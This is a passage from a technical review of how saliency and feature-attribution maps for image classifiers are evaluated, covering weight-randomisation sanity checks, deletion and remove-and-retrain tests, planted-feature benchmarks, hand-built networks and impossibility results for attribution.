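| AttnLRP (LRP adapted to transformers) | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
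| Routing game, τ = 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| Routing game, τ = 0.4, avoiding noisy paths | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

The tuned game put more of its attribution on the object than any other method. It also led on a second data set, Pascal VOC, scoring 0.459 against 0.413 for the next-best method. The researchers retuned the other methods for Pascal VOC but kept the game's settings unchanged.

But the older relevance rules were better at finding pixels whose removal lowers the score. Choosing the game's settings for this task improved its result from 7.48 to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP's 6.43. The sharper game was also much less stable than the version with $\tau = 1$. Raising the temperature worsened the localisation score because it spread the attribution into the surroundings, some of which the network had used.

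The framework can also be used to compare the paths through two networks instead of their maps. When the researchers replaced trained weights with random ones, the distribution of paths changed almost completely from the first layer they altered, even where the maps still looked alike. So the backward calculation does depend on the trained weights, but much of that information is lost when the method sums the paths into one number per pixel.

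## Do the maps change when the trained weights are destroyed?

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method gives the same map for it as for a trained network, the map can't explain what the trained network learned. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that several popular methods do this. Their longer study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed the observation into two tests that researchers still use.

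### Random weights and shuffled labels

The *parameter randomisation test* replaces trained weights with random numbers and compares the maps from before and after. In the cascading version, the researchers re-initialised the last layer and computed the map, then re-initialised the layer below as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. They also re-initialised single layers while leaving the others trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

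The *label randomisation test* compares the maps of a network trained on the correct labels with those of a network of the same architecture trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a 7 may be labelled 2. The researchers train the second network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. It can do this only by memorising them, and it does no better than chance on new images.

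The study used Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs, re-initialising its weights in 17 steps. It also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. It applied the label test only to these smaller networks.

To compare two maps, the researchers used three kinds of measure:

- *Spearman correlation* ranks the pixels in each map and correlates the ranks. They computed it both with the signs of the attributions and with absolute values.
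- *Structural similarity*, or SSIM, compares the averages, the variances and the covariance of the two maps in small windows.
- The third measure correlates histograms of the directions of edges in the two maps.

For pairs of unrelated random maps, all of these came out below 0.08.

### Which maps changed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed in the parameter test, whichever network or layer the researchers re-initialised, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM maps. Since Grad-CAM did change, the stable detail in these combined maps must come from guided backpropagation.

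For example, the researchers trained a network to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. For one X-ray, the trained network's guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a copy of the network with random weights, so a doctor could not have told from the map whether the network had learned anything.

In the label test, guided backpropagation's maps of digits changed visibly. But they still gave positive values to most of the digit, so someone could easily mistake them for sensible explanations. This fits Nie and colleagues' theorem that guided backpropagation partly recovers the image.

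A method that fails either test ignores something it should reflect, so it can't help answer questions about what a network has learned. Passing shows only that the maps depend on the weights in some way. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and displayed the output as a map would pass both tests. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

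### Why multiplying by the input preserves the outline

Randomising the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 left the outline of a bird recognisable in the gradient × input and integrated gradients maps, and the similarity measures that ignore sign stayed high. But the signed Spearman correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Five pixels are enough to show how this happens. Suppose a trained network and a random one have unrelated gradients for the same image:

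| Pixel value | Trained gradient | Random gradient | Value × trained | Value × random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 24 | 32 |
| 10 | −2 | 6 | −20 | 60 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The Spearman correlation between the absolute gradients before and after the weights are destroyed is 0. When the gradients are multiplied by the pixel values, the correlation between the absolute products is 0.89, because the product is zero at black pixels and tends to be large at bright ones, whatever the gradient is. With the signs kept, the correlation between the products is −0.05.

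Sundararajan and Taly (2018) found the same effect in integrated gradients in *A Note about*, their reply to the first report by Adebayo and colleagues. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. With a black reference input, these pixels get zero attribution from every network, and the shared zeros inflate the correlation between maps. Even two random positive maps have a correlation above 0.8 if half of their pixels are zero in both.

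When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 after the output layer was randomized. The image itself accounts for the remaining correlation, since multiplying the digit images by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives a correlation of 0.42. With all pixels included and the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero.

The attribution values from integrated gradients depend on the network's weights, but a map that ignores their signs can look much the same for a trained network and one with random weights. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative attributions separately, and agree that visualisation needs more work.

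Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the effect by leaving the factor $x_i - x_i'$ out of integrated gradients. For an Inception network with randomised layers, removing the factor reduced the SSIM with the original map by almost half. It mattered much less in a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, where the maps became dissimilar with or without the factor because word embeddings have no outline to preserve and the researchers added up positive and negative values within each word. They recommend computing maps both with and without the factor.

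### Edges without any training

An edge detector marks places where an image's brightness changes sharply. It uses no network or training data, so neither randomisation test changes its output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* nevertheless reports that edge maps look strikingly similar to some saliency maps for Inception v3. The most similar methods, guided backpropagation and its variants, were also the least sensitive to randomisation. An edge map can look like an explanation because edges often fall on the object.

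Untrained convolutional networks can produce edges too, even in the plain gradient. The study analyses a network that slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative of the score with respect to a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl},$$

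where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 elsewhere. Inside an area of uniform brightness, the filter gives the same output everywhere, so the nine ReLUs around a pixel are all on or all off. The gradient is therefore the same throughout the area. Near an edge, some of the nine may be on and others off, which gives a different value. A random filter is enough for this, so an outline in a map is no evidence of training. Whether the same mechanism explains edges in deep networks is a conjecture.

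### When the correct map should stay the same

The parameter test assumes that a correct map would change, but whether it does depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only thing in an MNIST image. A trained network responds to the digit and a random one may too, so their maps could be similar and both be correct. In causal inference terms, the task is a *confounder* because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps.

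They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network should respond to something different from a random one:

- In one task, half of the digits lack their bottom half, and the network has to tell whole digits from cut ones.
- In another, most images contain a digit and an added shape. One network learns to name the digit and another to name the type of shape, both with 99% accuracy.
- The last task pairs two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only the objects in one group of classes determine the label, and the network reached an accuracy of about 77%.

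In the first task, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In the other two, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label, while the maps for random networks did not single it out.

These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network, but they don't show that it is as good as the plain gradient, because the evidence is example maps judged by eye. The tasks also compare networks with different training, and a network that has learned to ignore baboons may have lost the filters that respond to them. So guided backpropagation could still have its other fault, which is giving nearly the same map for two classes in one network.

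If the objection holds, an unchanged map counts against a method only when the two networks respond to different parts of the image. A random network can't estimate a child's age from the X-rays, but its output may still depend mostly on the bones. The same map could then be correct for both networks, but it would still be useless for checking whether the network has learned to estimate age.

### What survives in a half-random network

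In the cascading test, the lower layers keep their trained weights until the end. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that this limits how much a correct map can change. If the trained layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can either, whether its weights are trained or random. A correct map should therefore leave the lake dark in both cases.

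Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives signals from two equally large groups of units, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it with a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(10) \approx 0.03.$$

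When only the later layers are randomised, the regions that activated the last trained layer most strongly will probably still dominate the output. Residual networks preserve even more of the original signal, because their skip connections carry it past the randomised weights. When Binder and colleagues re-initialised a late layer of ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the network.

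*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of classifiers for crop diseases, shows how this affects the reading of a result. It reports these Spearman correlations with the original maps, averaged over 40 images of apple leaves:

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| The next four blocks as well | 0.29 | 0.32 |
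| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that low-level image structure determines much of its map. But the correlation drops sharply once the middle blocks are randomized, which suggests that the map depended on features the network had learned there. The map hardly depended on the classifier, which turns those features into a diagnosis. This is still a serious fault for anyone who wants to know why the network chose one disease over another.

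SplitLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, is a more extreme case. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) re-initialised the last three layers of VGG16 and found a Spearman correlation of about 1.00 between SplitLRP's maps before and after.

### Noise gets a good score

Binder and colleagues have a second objection, which concerns the similarity measures. One factor in SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

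where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. The same holds for Spearman correlation.

The randomisation test can't separate the effect of destroying the weights from the noise a method produces anyway. This favours the plain gradient, which is noisy even in a trained network. In tests that blur the highlighted parts of an image, guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the plain gradient, although they had done worse under randomisation. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the weights, and conclude that the test can show whether it does but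 shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

A control can help show whether a change in the maps is only noise. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather forecasts by a graph neural network, randomised all the weights with five different seeds and compared the integrated gradients of the random networks with one another and with those of the trained network. The random networks' maps were always more similar to each other than to the trained network's map. If noise alone had caused the difference from the trained network, the random networks' maps should have differed from each other just as much.

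The choice of measure can also hide a change. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a vision transformer for medical images and compared one method's maps before and after. The top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 10.9%, about as much as chance would give, yet the maps' cosine similarity was 0.963, which alone would suggest that they had barely changed. Smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks are. Even with a fixed measure, results for single images depend on the method. In *Playing the network backward*, most of the images whose gradient maps changed least were not those whose relevance maps changed least.

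### Two revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two replacements for the parameter test. One of them, *Smooth MPRT*, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, as SmoothGrad does, so that noise lowers the similarity less. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, which destroys features that would otherwise survive.

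*Efficient MPRT* doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values of each map into a histogram and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy after all the weights have become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random}) - \xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}.$$

The idea is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map should become more disordered as well.

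Averaging made the gradient methods look worse, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, and hardly affected guided backpropagation. But the gap between methods narrowed only slightly. On VGG-16, the largest SSIM difference between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34. Under the entropy test, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original finding.

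That reversal deserves some caution because a histogram does not record positions. If the same values moved from the dog to the sky, the map would score zero, as if nothing had changed. In some settings, the entropy test also ranked Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad below a random attribution.

Hedström and colleagues checked the tests by measuring whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the entropy test between 0.55 and 0.74. Each revised test beat the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, often by very little.

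The maps from all ten attribution methods in the study changed to some degree when the weights became random, so Hedström and colleagues count all ten methods as passing. This seems to contradict the 2018 result for guided backpropagation, but much of the disagreement is about how much a map has to change for its method to pass. Neither study derives a threshold from how much a correct map would change.

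### Object detectors

An object detector outputs a box around each object as well as its class, so one can compute a map for the class score or for a coordinate of the box. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied both randomisation tests to such networks. They scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map of a random network still traced edges or highlighted only the detected object. A higher score means that the map was more sensitive to the weights, and 7 is the maximum:

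| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Adding SmoothGrad to either method didn't change its scores. The label test used a detector of debris in sonar images, and every method gave different maps after the detector was trained on random labels and boxes.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. The table supports this only in part. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so guided backpropagation's score of 7 on that detector is the plain gradient's score. In Faster R-CNN, a checkerboard pattern remained in the guided backpropagation maps after randomisation and kept their similarity high. The scores come from only 15 images, but they are still a good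 reason to repeat the test on the network one wants to explain, since a pass on Inception v3 may not carry over to a different architecture.

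## Do the highlighted features drive the prediction?

A direct way to check a map is to change the pixels it ranks highest and measure what happens to the score. A *deletion* test replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a fixed value such as black or grey, a few per cent at a time, and records the network's confidence in the class after each step. If the ranking is good, confidence should fall quickly. An *insertion* test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so confidence should rise quickly. The area under the confidence curve summarises each test and should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

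Both tests use images unlike anything in the network's training data. Hooker and colleagues measured the effect of this on ResNet-50, which is 76.68% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information about the class, and the first network failed mainly because it hadn't been trained on images like them. So a steep fall in a deletion test may mean that the map found the important pixels, or only that the network performs badly on images with pixels removed.

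Hooker and colleagues also built a data set with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though the first features removed were all useless, so this ranking scored well on the deletion test.

Redundant features cause a different error. If either of two inputs is enough to keep the score at 1, as in the earlier two-input example of saturation, a deletion test counts whichever input goes first as useless. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*

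### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues proposed *remove-and-retrain*, or ROAR, to separate missing information from strange images:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
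4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

The new network has learned what the holes look like, so its accuracy should fall only if the holes removed useful information. For comparison, the researchers also removed pixels at random and pixels chosen by an edge detector, two methods that don't use the network. The table shows the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels in a data set of bird photographs and another of food photographs. Lower accuracy means the method was better at finding useful pixels.

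| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Plain gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

On ImageNet, accuracy was 63.53% with random removal, 66.75% with the plain gradient, 68.20% with integrated gradients and 70.38% with guided backpropagation. It fell to 11.09% with SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and to 10.41% with VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over such copies. When nine tenths of every bird photograph were removed according to SmoothGrad's ranking, a new network was almost as accurate as on intact photographs.

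The finding that the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation are worse than random applies to signed rankings. For that result, Hooker and colleagues kept the signs, so a pixel with a strongly negative derivative ranked last and stayed in the image. When they squared the values first, which gives the same ranking as the absolute values in the 2013 recipe, all three methods did slightly better than random.

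Squaring alone doesn't explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a retrained network can probably compensate for scattered missing pixels much better than for a missing object. The test may therefore favour maps that highlight solid regions over maps that highlight scattered pixels.

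*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) provides some evidence that remove-and-retrain favors smooth maps. In its remove-and-retrain experiment on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, but the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed their maps. Smoothing can't have added information about what the network uses. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) calls this effect a "blurriness bias".

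Retraining also changes the network being tested. Suppose the original network relied only on feature A, but feature B predicts the label equally well. After researchers remove A, the new network uses B and is just as accurate, so a correct attribution fails the test. Hooker and colleagues accept that unchanged accuracy is ambiguous for this reason, but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels mattered to the original network.

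### What the holes give away

The pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and $x'$ the image after the removed pixels have new values. Then

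$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the last is the information the mask adds once the image is known. If the holes are easy to see, the image already reveals the mask, so the last term is zero and does not offset the information leaked by the mask.

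Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right of an image, and the pixels removed using a perfect map are exactly the object. The background contains no information about the class, but the position of the hole contains one bit, which is enough to identify the class. If the hole is visibly grey, the retrained network is 100% accurate and the perfect map fails the test. If the new pixel values hide the hole completely, the last term becomes one bit and cancels the leak, and accuracy drops to chance, which is 50%.

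Several methods may have done worse than random in remove-and-retrain partly because the pixels they remove can trace the outline of an object, such as a bird, and so reveal its class, while randomly removed pixels do not.

Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removals hard to detect. With this replacement, skipping retraining hardly changed the results and saved up to 99% of the computation. ROAD also ranked variants of integrated gradients consistently whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first, while the older procedure gave conflicting rankings. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the blurriness bias in ROAD too.

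Another way to avoid the leak is to plant a pattern in the images. Yang and colleagues use classifiers that change their prediction when an image contains such a pattern, then replace the highest-ranked pixels with those from the clean original. The restored pixels contain no extra information about the class that the pattern triggers, so the mask leaks almost nothing about that class.

### Forcing a network to use a planted feature

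Removal tests have no known right answer to compare a map with. Zhou and colleagues created one by altering the data. Their motivating example is a cancer centre that prints a timestamp on its X-rays. Because most of its patients have cancer, a network could learn to predict cancer from the timestamp instead of the scan.

Adding such a mark to the images isn't enough, because the network may ignore it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, for example, used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal, on the assumption that a correct map would highlight the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on this data and found that it was highly accurate when shown only the background, but also when shown only the animal.

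They therefore took photographs of two bird species and flipped each label with a probability of 50%, so that nothing about the bird predicted its new label. Then they altered every image that had one of the two new labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A network whose accuracy on this data is much higher than 50% must be using the alteration.

The researchers trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them were more than 95% accurate. For these networks, almost all of the attribution should fall in the altered region. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and two methods that don't need gradients, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image, and SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. None of the five methods consistently put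 close to 100% of its attribution in the altered region. SHAP did best, with 69% when that region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map.

This is a serious failure for anyone who wants to find a hidden timestamp, but it doesn't show that the gradients were wrong as derivatives. Although high accuracy means that the bird's feathers don't decide the answer, the logit can still vary a little with them, and the plain gradient measures this variation.

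In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) tested attribution methods without knowing exactly how much each feature mattered. They pasted objects such as dogs into pictures of scenes such as bedrooms, and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good method should therefore give the dog much more attribution in the object network than in the scene network.

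They also checked whether the scene network's maps gave a pasted dog less attribution than the scenery it covered, and whether a map stayed the same after they added a dog designed not to change the output. The methods ranked differently on the three measures. According to *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, the results favour the plain gradient, and several other methods are more likely to highlight features that don't matter.

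### Why gradients highlight an uninformative block

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli were less favourable. They changed remove-and-retrain to compare the top and bottom of a pixel ranking. One network trains on images that keep only the pixels with the largest gradients, and another on images that keep only those with the smallest. *DiffROAR* is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. It should be positive if larger gradients mark more useful pixels, and it averages zero for a random ranking.

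They ranked pixels by the absolute value of the gradient, so the qualification about Hooker and colleagues' result doesn't apply. DiffROAR was positive at every level of removal for fully connected networks trained on photographs of house numbers. Across their four data sets, however, they conclude that the gradients of networks trained in the standard way can badly violate the expected order.

This test has no known answer either, so they built *BlockMNIST*, the two-block images described earlier. The informative block, which can be in either position, contains a handwritten digit that determines the class. The other block contains the same square with two diagonals in every image. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of networks trained to resist small changes to the image highlighted only the digit.

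The researchers call the highlighting of the uninformative block *feature leakage*. They proved that it happens in infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on a simplified version of the data.

Whether this makes the map wrong depends on what the map is for. A network that has to find digits in either position must be able to respond to strokes at the top, even when the digit is at the bottom, and the gradient may correctly reflect this response. Zhou and colleagues would probably accept such a map, because they count every region where an informative feature can appear in some image, since a network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence. Shah and colleagues want a map to show where the evidence is in this image, and the plain gradient fails by that standard.

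### A network with weights set by hand

Even when researchers design the data so that they know which features are informative, a network can solve the task in an unintended way. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed images with informative objects in the centre and at the edges. A trained network was 100% accurate but used only the objects at the edges, so a test that required the map to highlight the central objects would have penalised a correct attribution.

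They therefore stopped training networks and set the weights by hand. Their main network counts the pixels of each of several known colours and outputs the most common colour. Since every pixel of that colour adds the same amount to the count, the correct attribution is known exactly. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, so it's comparable in size to a small trained classifier.

To recognise a colour such as (255, 127, 0), the network checks each channel for one exact value. For a value $N$, it first builds a step that rises from 0 at $i$ to 1 at $i+1$, and then subtracts one step from another:

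$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big),$$

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big).$$

The result is 1 at $N$ and 0 at every other whole number. The network adds the results for red, green and blue, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU, which leaves 1 only if all three channels match.

In this construction, $I_N$ is tent-shaped between whole numbers, with its peak at $N$, and every pixel of the right colour sits exactly on the peak. Changing such a pixel's red value in either direction lowers the score, but backpropagation returns a plain gradient of 1 there because of its convention for the ReLU's derivative at zero. So an attribution can mark all the right pixels and still misstate the effect of a small change.

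DeepSHAP, one of the methods they tested, combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. It highlighted the right pixels but gave some positive values and others negative ones, even when the pixels were close together and had similar colours.

The researchers also used the hand-built network to test deletion under controlled conditions. They added channels that switch on only for colours outside the design and feed into the count through random weights. This imitates a trained network's unpredictable response to unfamiliar images. Replacing pixels with an unfamiliar colour disturbs the count in ways unrelated to the pixels' importance. They conclude that the usual removal tests are unreliable, which agrees with what Hooker and colleagues found in trained networks.

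### A benchmark across eight image models

Most of these tests used convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?*, from August 2026, compared 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and seven newer models based wholly or partly on transformers. It used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout and took absolute values for every method.

The benchmark tested localisation in two ways. The easier test checks whether the map's brightest pixel lies inside a box around the object. The boxes are large, so a random pixel lands inside 61% of the time. The plain gradient scored 82% on ResNet-50 but 58% to 66% on five of the other models, which is about chance. The stricter test measures how much of the attribution falls within the object's exact outline, and a random map scores 0.18 on it.

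The benchmark also measured faithfulness by deletion. Its *faithfulness estimate* removes 448 pixel values at a time and compares their attributions with the change in the output. Higher is better on both measures in the table:

| Model | Share on object, plain gradient | Share on object, Grad-CAM | Faithfulness estimate, plain gradient | Faithfulness estimate, Grad-CAM | Plain gradient's rank in faithfulness |
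|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.138 | 0.229 | 5th of 11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.30 | 0.56 | −0.050 | 0.013 | 10th of 13 |
| Swin-B | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.159 | 0.052 | 1st of 11 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.228 | −0.005 | 1st of 11 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.307 | −0.093 | 1st of 11 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.044 | −0.005 | 2nd of 11 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.114 | 0.149 | 5th of 11 |
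| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.156 | 0.114 | 1st of 11 |

The plain gradient was among the worst methods at locating objects, yet it had the highest faithfulness estimate on four of the eight models. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM put more than twice as much of its attribution on the object as the plain gradient did, but Grad-CAM's faithfulness estimate was negative. Choosing between the two by localisation would therefore mean picking the method with the lower faithfulness estimate for this model.

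The plain gradient's lead in faithfulness is uncertain. After correction for testing five measures, the differences between methods just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). According to the benchmark, this is inconclusive because eight models give the test little power. The estimate also comes from deleting parts of images without retraining the models, so it may be affected by how the models respond to unfamiliar images.

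Another common measure, *faithfulness correlation*, showed no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). It changes random sets of 224 pixels, less than half a per cent of the image, and correlates their attributions with the effect on the output. The average scores of all methods lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while scores for single images typically varied by more than 0.2. A small advantage on this measure may therefore be noise.

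The methods ranked differently on different kinds of network. Their localisation rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 between models, where 1 would mean the same order, and only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM's failure on the EfficientViT models seems to come from their form of attention, which mixes information from the whole image at every position. This leaves the final grid flatter than in Swin-B, so the map's peak often misses the object.

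### How the replacement value changes the result

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined the deletion test itself, using a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into those with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They repeated the test with different replacements for the removed patches, including values far darker or brighter than anything in the scans. They also tried *attention masking*, which makes the transformer ignore a patch, so no replacement value is needed.

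They tested seven methods based on attention, gradients or both, but not the plain gradient. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for some of them, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout follows attention through the layers and weights it by gradients.

| Method | Very dark | Darkest value in the scan | Very bright | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
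| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With very dark patches, every method did about as well as a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. With attention masking, all three methods in the table did clearly better than random. A researcher who had used only dark patches could have concluded that the maps were useless.

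Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the best method changes with the replacement. This evidence is weaker, because gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM never differed by more than 0.01 and their confidence intervals overlapped. The network was also only 57% accurate, and the test set had 116 scans.

The researchers also warn about comparing methods that explain a particular class with methods that don't. Attention weights are the same for every class, whereas Grad-CAM explains one chosen class. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than using attention from the last layer alone (0.407). Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from being given the class to explain.

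### What a complete attribution cannot answer

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is expected, because some methods measure how sensitive the prediction is to a feature, while others measure how much the feature contributed to it.

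Even a single method can give conflicting rankings when two features contain nearly the same information. Equally accurate networks may each rely on a different one of the two, so retraining a network can change a faithful ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a different limit, which applies to methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. This form of linearity requires that if the score is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem is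 therefore narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The theorem is about using an attribution to infer how the score responds when one feature changes near the input. For example, someone refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would help. A rule for answering such questions has a *sensitivity* and a *specificity*, which here mean the worst-case probabilities of recognising one kind of behaviour when it is present and of not reporting it when it is absent. The theorem says that for any rule based only on a complete and linear attribution,

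$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip that ignores the network already achieves 0.5 for both. No rule based on such an attribution can guarantee anything better.

The reason is that these attributions depend on what the model does all the way to the reference input. Three small networks with one input show the effect, with a reference input of 0 and an actual input of 2:

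| Network | Score at 0 | Score at 2 | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

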